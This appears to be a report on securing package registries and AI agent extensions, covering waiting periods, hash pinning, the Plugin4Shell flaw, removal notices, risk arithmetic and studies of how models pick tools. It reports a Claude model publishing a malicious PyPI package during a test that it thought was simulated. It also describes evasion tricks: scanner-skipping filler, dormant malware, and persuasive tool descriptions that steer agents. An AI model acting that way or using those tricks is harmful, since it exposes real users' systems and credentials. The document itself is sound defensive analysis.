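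The strongest protections, trusted and staged publishing, are still optional, and adoption is uneven (InfoQ, 2026). GitHub has generally favoured changes that work without maintainers' help. Many developers also want authors to sign their own packages, but for a decade npm has declined to require this because it might deter contributors. That concern is reasonable for a volunteer with a few dozen users, but less convincing for the few maintainers whose accounts could be used to harm millions of people. npm could therefore start by requiring staged publishing for the most popular packages.

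### Why waiting works only if someone else looks first

Developers can set their tools to ignore versions less than, say, three days old. PyPI recommends this, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026. Dependabot doesn't delay security fixes, because waiting would leave known flaws open.

Waiting three days to install new releases would have protected users from the malicious versions of LiteLLM, telnyx and axios, all of which the registries removed or quarantined within four hours. But reports from LiteLLM's early users protected everyone else, and if everyone had waited, those reports would not have come until the wait was over.

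Suppose that users' reports are the only way to find malware, and that the first report always comes after 62,000 downloads, as it roughly did for LiteLLM. The time to the first report is then:

time = 79 minutes / share of downloads that don't wait

If users delay 90% of downloads by three days, the first report of the malware comes after about 13 hours, well before the delayed installs begin. If they delay 99%, only about 34,000 downloads occur in the first three days, so the delayed installs begin before anyone has reported the malware.

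A less popular package has the same problem even if nobody waits. One with 1% of LiteLLM's downloads would also get only 34,000 in three days, and most ClawHub skills have had far fewer than that in total. The figure of 62,000 comes from a single attack, and a more obvious theft might be reported after far fewer downloads, but users of an obscure skill can't count on someone else to discover a problem within three days.

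Researchers and scanners can check a new version without waiting for ordinary users to install it. Elastic Security Labs, for example, spotted ChainDrop with a program that monitors npm for malicious packages. A waiting period gives such programs time to work, so a registry that introduces one should also scan every new version before the period ends. Even then, an attacker could write malware that does nothing for the first week, which a short sandbox test might miss.

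Waiting does little good if reviewers and scanners miss the malware for months. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign that has published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023.

The first system to inspect a package also needs protection. Trent recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a Claude model published a malicious PyPI package during a security test because it believed it was in a simulation. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but by then the package had run on 15 real systems. It stole the login details of one of them, a security company's scanner.

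### Why a verdict needs an exact version

A scanner could have correctly passed LiteLLM on 23 March, but its verdict would have been useless to someone who installed the new, malicious version the next day. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the latest version, based on the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute. At that rate, there would be about 258,000 installations in 152 minutes, and the 119,000 malicious downloads were 46% of that.

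Pinning would have protected the other users from the sudden change. A secure pin records a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The installation tool recalculates the hash and rejects the file if the two don't match. PyPI warns that a list of only package names and version numbers isn't a secure lock, because it doesn't include hashes.

A useful scan result would therefore include the files' hashes and the scan date. It should also cover everything the extension installs, since the malware in the axios attack was in a dependency, plain-crypto-js. Users who pin a version stop receiving security fixes until they choose a newer one. Pinning also can't make a harmful version safe, so users need to check a version before they pin it.

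Many agent extensions still lack this protection. Red Hat (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plugins can come without a pinned version or a hash, so someone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment. Some marketplaces pin plugins to a particular commit, but in 2026 researchers found that pinning could fail too.

### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed a flaw in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. A marketplace could review a plugin and pin it to one commit, and the agent would request that commit without checking that the code it received matched. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent still reported the correct pin.

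Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything. The attacker first had to control the plugin's repository, for example by stealing its owner's account. This is realistic, since AIR's earlier research described the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills that 134,000 agents used.

The fix is for the agent to compare the code it has fetched with the pin and stop if they don't match. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line change. A marketplace can't fully solve the problem itself, because the agent fetches the code.

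AIR told the four companies about the flaw in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared its account with the companies' own pages on 27 September and listed these fixes:

| Agent | Fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

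AIR, which sells its own marketplace, says that "millions" of agents were vulnerable, but that doesn't mean attackers reached them. OpenAI confirms in its public changelog that Codex now verifies pinned plugins, which supports AIR's account of the problem.

Users may not have known that they needed to update. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to later changes in a repository. Anthropic confirmed to AIR that it had fixed the problem, but the release notes for that version of Claude Code didn't mention the fix.

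### Removing a listing and disabling installed copies

Removing a malicious extension from a registry protects people who haven't installed it yet, but leaves existing copies on users' computers. After npm removed the malicious axios versions, CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* told organisations to return to a safe version, delete plain-crypto-js and check their systems for leftover files. This is difficult because, according to United Nations University, the installed package looked clean afterwards. A record of which versions a computer installed, and when, may be better evidence than the files that remain.

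Some systems can also disable installed copies. Microsoft keeps a list of malicious Visual Studio Code extensions, and the editor automatically uninstalls any that a user has. This is much better than relying on users to hear about the problem, but it may leave part of the attack behind. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an extension that gave its attackers a separate way to log in to the computer, which might still work after the extension is uninstalled.

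ChainDrop could survive the removal of an infected package because it added itself to the Claude and Visual Studio Code settings in the victim's projects. It could restart when someone opened one of those projects. In some cases, it also installed a program that monitored a stolen token and could do further damage if the owner cancelled the token. Microsoft therefore recommends replacing keys from a clean computer and rebuilding affected systems.

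Unit 42 says its reports led OpenClaw to delete the five harmful skills from ClawHub and ban the accounts involved, which shows that an agent registry can already do both. But one of the five, omnicogg, was still available in mid-May, two months after JFrog had exposed it. Its publisher had added 22 MB of filler to one file, which can make scanners skip the file, and VirusTotal had passed the skill. ClawHub could have refused any skill with a file too large to scan, since a text file of instructions rarely needs to be that long.

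Unit 42 doesn't describe any step to disable installed copies. An installed copy of money-radar, the financial-advice skill, could therefore keep fetching recommendations from its publisher's server after ClawHub deleted the listing. Some earlier ClawHub skills also created scheduled tasks that kept running after users removed them.

Agent registries could publish a notice for each removal, listing the skill's name, versions and file hashes, the reason, and the keys that users should replace. A host agent could check its installed skills against these notices whenever it started, and refuse to load any that matched. Hashes would also identify exact copies with different names. The list would have to be complete to be reliable, which takes work. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that security notices didn't cover all the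 npm packages in the MALFEX campaign.

Automatic disabling also gives the registry considerable power. A mistaken notice could stop a company's work, and an attacker who controlled the list could switch off security tools. As a compromise, the agent could stop loading the skill, explain why and let the user restore it. An ordinary program, not the language model, should check for notices, because a malicious skill could contain instructions to ignore them.

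## Turning signals into an installation decision

Publisher checks, ratings, scans and badges can change a user's estimate of how likely an extension is to be malicious. The decision to install it also depends on what the user would gain and what an attacker could take.

### The expected-loss rule

A user who wants to come out ahead on average should install an extension when:

p × L < B

Installing an extension makes sense only if p is below B / L, where p is the chance that the extension is malicious, B is the benefit of using it, and L is the loss if it is malicious. Suppose a calendar skill would save its user $20 worth of time, and a thief with the user's access to files, accounts and passwords could do $50,000 of damage. Then p must be below 20 / 50,000, or 0.04%. If the agent instead runs the skill in an isolated environment that contains nothing but the calendar, a thief might do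 only $500 of damage, and the limit rises to 20 / 500, or 4%.

The trust score an extension needs therefore depends on the access it will have. The table below shows this for the scanner in the earlier example, which caught 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. The table assumes that 0.16% of skills are malicious in an ordinary month and 12% during an attack, the share on ClawHub during ClawHavoc.

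| Scan result | Chance of malice | Expected loss, full access | Expected loss, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary month | 0.017% | $8 | $0.08 |
| No scan, ordinary month | 0.16% | $80 | $0.80 |
| Clean, during an attack | 1.4% | $710 | $7 |
| Flagged, ordinary month | 2.8% | $1,400 | $14 |
| Flagged, during an attack | 71% | $35,500 | $355 |

A user who stands to gain $20 should give full access only to a skill with a clean scan in an ordinary month. With isolation, every row except the last is acceptable. The flagged skill at $14 is still a poor choice if another skill with a clean scan does the same job, so B should be the gain over the next best option.

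These results depend on rough guesses. If the scanner caught only 21.6% of malicious skills, as VirusTotal did in *MalSkillBench*, a clean scan would leave an expected loss of about $66 with full access. The rule also uses averages, so someone who couldn't recover from losing $50,000 should require a chance lower than 0.04%. Isolation can also remove the benefit along with the risk, since a calendar skill is useless without access to a calendar.

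The benefit of installing a skill is also uncertain. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared five marketplace skills on each of 23 tasks, using three combinations of model and agent. In 27 of the 69 comparisons, the choice of skill changed how often the agent succeeded. With one combination, the skills ranked first, third and fourth did worse overall than using no skill. The first-ranked skills were not the best group with any combination. Under the rule, a skill that doesn't help should not be installed, no matter how safe it is.

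### Combining signals

An average can hide a theft, so users should treat the most important checks as conditions that an extension must meet. For a skill that can read passwords, reasonable conditions would be:

- The publisher is the person or company that the user means to trust.
- A scan of this exact version found nothing serious.
- The skill needs no access beyond what its task requires.
- No registry has issued a removal notice for it.

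A missing result should count as a failure. Ratings and documentation can then help the user choose among the skills that pass.

Each added condition also rejects some harmless skills. If each of the four wrongly rejects 5% of them, and the mistakes are unrelated, together they reject about 19%. That may be worthwhile for a password manager, but a skill that only formats text doesn't need to meet all four conditions.

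Users can also go wrong by counting one piece of evidence several times. Suppose high downloads, a high search rank and good ratings are each twice as common among harmless skills as among malicious ones. Someone who treats them as independent will halve the 0.16% chance of malice three times, to 0.02%, and install the skill with full access.

But *Skill-Composer* (2026) lists popularity ranking among the ways marketplaces retrieve skills, so the rank may only repeat the download count. The ratings may then come from users who found the skill because it ranked highly. If the three signals together provide little more evidence than one, the chance that the skill is malicious is still about 0.08%, and the expected loss is $40 instead of $10.

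A useful test of whether two signals are independent is whether an attacker could produce both with one easy action. Silverfort's fake downloads raised both its skill's download count and its rank, but faking downloads doesn't help an attacker prove control of a bank's domain. ClawHub's final verdict also adds little to the scanner results behind it, because it partly summarizes them.

### What skills can reach, and what they declare

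The third condition is hard to check because most skills don't declare what access they need. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 listings from skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August 2026, leaving out the most popular skills and those hardly anyone used. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do. An agent also ran all but three skills in a sandbox.

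| Capability inferred from the files | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Reading passwords or keys | 13% |

A skill that can run shell commands can usually do most of the other things in the table too. These capabilities are often legitimate. Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, where misuse could do serious damage, 1,306 had a benign verdict. For those skills, reducing L matters more to the expected-loss rule than finding malice.

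Authors can list a skill's tools in a field at the top of SKILL.md, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header did so. Of those 770, 59% understated what the skill could do and 39% overstated it (some did both). Only 166 declarations were accurate, so a rule that required an accurate declaration would reject 97.3% of the listings with a readable header.

The field is also meant to list tools that the agent may use without asking the user, not to limit the skill. In at least one major agent, every other tool remains available. The field cannot express access to passwords. An author who lists the shell to be open with users may remove the prompt that would have warned them before a command ran. A registry that rewarded such declarations could therefore make skills more dangerous.

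Pandey and colleagues suggest that registries work out each skill's capabilities from its files and review risky combinations. In their sample, 397 listings could both read passwords or keys and send data out, and 628 had access to private data, took in untrusted content and could send data out. At 30 minutes each, one reviewer could read those 628 in about eight weeks. ClawHub had over 85,000 skills by November, according to *Skill-Composer*. If a tenth of them had the same three capabilities, two or three reviewers would need a year to read them.

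Popularity would be a poor way to choose which listings to read. On ClawHub, the share of listings with a threat signal fell from 4.6% in the lowest download group to 2.0% in the highest, but on skillsmp it showed no trend across groups. The share with risky capabilities rose with popularity on both.

The figures come from a scanner built and operated by Pandey and colleagues' company, Metano Labs, and the underlying scan reports are not public. A model inferred the capabilities, and only about one skill in twelve used a shell in the sandbox. A skill may not use every capability in one short session, so neither figure establishes how often skills need shell access in practice.

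The study's human check also shows how hard it is to justify full access. The researchers read 140 benign listings in full and found no missed threats, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. That bound is low enough for the isolated calendar skill but about 50 times too high for the skill with full access. To show a rate below 0.04%, they would have had to read about 7,500 listings and find no missed threats.

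### How language models choose among tools

An agent that picks its own extensions could apply the expected-loss rule, but experiments suggest that models respond strongly to factors that have little to do with safety or usefulness. Most of these experiments gave a model several tools that could do the same job and recorded which one it called. This is close to choosing an extension, but the model doesn't install anything.

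*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five equivalent tools, rotating the order so that each tool came first equally often. An unbiased model would have chosen each tool a fifth of the time, but most models favoured either one provider or the tools near the top of the list. How closely a tool's description matched the request best predicted whether models would choose it, and any publisher, including a malicious one, can write a description that matches closely.

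Praise in a tool's description also makes agents more likely to choose it. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) added phrases such as "A favorite among developers" to one of two tool descriptions. Four such phrases together raised the tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models. When the descriptions were identical, being listed first gave a tool an advantage of about 72 points. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, increased a tool's share no more than adding one superlative. Other edits can have even larger effects. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a tool's description could make two models use it over ten times more often.

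Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and tested which tools five models released in 2026 chose. The parameter schema, the list of inputs a tool accepts, had the most influence. When an email tool's "to" field was renamed "recipient_id", models chose it over an otherwise identical rival only 1–10% of the time. Descriptions that explained the inputs also helped, but tool names rarely had a clear effect. When tools for creating an issue differed only in name, four of the five models chose the one listed first in 79–96% of trials.

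The favored position in the list can vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the first tool in that test but the second in one of Wang's tests. A registry therefore can't correct for position with a fixed adjustment, but it can shuffle the list.

The best evidence on displayed scores comes from a shopping experiment. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 models chose between similar products in an online store. For 14 of them, a higher customer rating made a product roughly 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to be chosen, compared with 5 points for people. The ratings differed by at most ten points out of 100, and larger gaps had little more influence than smaller ones. If agents treat trust scores the same way, they could regularly choose a skill scoring 86 over one scoring 84, although the difference might come entirely from documentation.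 In one example, Silverfort's agent chose the company's test skill for its high score.

Models were more reliable when the user's request determined which tools were suitable. When the user asked to copy in a second recipient, all five models that Li and colleagues tested chose the only tool that could do it. In Wang's study, praise raised the choice of tools that openly demanded unnecessary data by at most about 3 points. But the requests in that study told the model that no personal data was needed, and someone trying to steal data would not demand it openly.

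A warning in the agent's instructions is a weak defence. Wang told five models that some tools were commercial partners, and only one became noticeably less likely to choose the promoted tool. Labelling that tool with three stars and the words "commercial partner" reduced its share by 13 to 42 percentage points, though the test can't separate the effects of the stars and the words. Stronger models may do better, since Wang's main experiments used two small models and Li and colleagues turned extended reasoning off or kept it to a minimum.

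### What to leave to a person or a fixed rule

An ordinary program should check all the safety conditions, not just removal notices. It can compare a hash or a publisher's domain with a list, and praise in an extension's description does not affect the result.

A fixed rule can handle much of the search as well. *SkillSeek* (2026) found that agents completed about as many tasks with a standard two-stage search program as with a language model managing the search, and the program avoided the cost of running the model. The program could then give the agent a short list of tools in random order, with limits and required access in separate fields and no sales text. In Wang's test, such fields raised one model's correct choices from 49% to 88% when tools had different numeric limits.

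The model can then decide which approved tool fits the request, since that depends on what the user means. Blankenstein and colleagues propose removing irrelevant tools and choosing among the rest at random, which treats publishers more fairly. But for installed skills, a new random choice each time would eventually expose the user to all of them. If five skills each have a 0.017% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 0.08%, twice the limit for full access. Choosing one at random and keeping it would be safer.

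The user should decide whether a new extension may read passwords, spend money or send out private data, because only the user knows how much a loss would harm them. Pandey and colleagues point to evidence that people get used to security warnings and stop paying attention, so the agent should ask about few other cases.

### What organisations do

Companies can turn these decisions into policy. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, under the guidance organisations should keep a registry of trusted outside components and use only those on their approved list.

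An approved list works only if the agent checks something that users can't easily change. In November 2025, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) announced that Visual Studio Code could block servers missing from a company's private registry. But GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* warns that this check relies only on a server's name or ID, so a user can bypass it by editing a configuration file.

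GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a stricter method, which the company now recommends. Administrators can approve or block an online server by its web address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. If several policies apply, a server must satisfy all of them, and the software blocks any server it can't verify. This is the same principle as requiring every critical check to pass.

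Claude Code has similar controls. Anthropic explains that an administrator can install a file that makes it load only the MCP servers the organisation has chosen, plus any built into the app that started the session. Administrators can also limit which plugin marketplaces employees use. According to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, this limit applies to updates as well as new installations, so it also covers marketplaces employees added earlier.

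The same policy can also pin versions. Atlan, a data company, tells customers to pin its plugin to the version tag their organisation approved and to make the settings file read-only for ordinary users. An agent that runs with an employee's permissions then can't edit the file either. A commit hash, as in Docker's catalogue, would be a stronger pin than a tag. The list also needs to cover what each skill installs. In the profiling study, 2,830 of the 2,871 listings that declared dependencies had at least one unpinned dependency.

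Installation policies leave some gaps. A policy file on a laptop doesn't reach an agent that runs on someone else's computers, so Anthropic applies marketplace limits through its website for some remote sessions. An organisation can approve an online server's address but can't control what the publisher runs there. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of control when a company's agents deal with outside agents.

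### Does approval drive people around it?

The main objection to approved lists is that they slow people down. Suppose 50 employees would each save $10 a week with a new skill. A two-week approval process then costs the company $1,000. If a malicious skill would cost the company $1 million, and review lowers the chance of installing one from 0.16% to 0.017%, the review prevents about $1,430 in expected losses. That is $430 more than the delay costs, but a third week of delay would use up the gain.

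Employees who ignore the process can remove even that benefit. If each of the 50 employees has a 5% chance of installing the skill privately, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. One copy may be enough to let an attacker into the company's systems, so the company could accept the delay and still face most of the risk.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. TechInformed reports a survey, commissioned by the security company Token Security, in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about. That is consistent with employees avoiding approval, but the survey didn't establish why the agents were there, and some companies may have had no approval process. A better test would compare how many unapproved extensions employees install before and after a company introduces a list, or under fast and slow approval.

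Companies may also lack the tools to track which extensions their developers install. The consultancy Xebia wrote that GitHub gave organisations no record of which Copilot plugins their developers had installed, or from where. By contrast, it said, regulated companies usually pass npm and PyPI packages through a private server, an approved list and a scanner.

Shorter tool lists can also make agents better at their work. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) found that a model chose the right tool 93.1% of the time when a program adjusted the length of the list to each request, compared with 87.1% when the model always saw five tools. A company's approved list wouldn't adjust to each request, and it could easily leave out the one tool an employee needs.

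The best answer to the objection is probably to approve skills faster when they could do less harm. A program could approve an isolated skill within minutes if it passes the basic checks, and people could review only skills with dangerous combinations of access. In the profiling study, about one listing in ten combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If employees requested a similar mix, about a tenth of their requests would have to wait for a reviewer.
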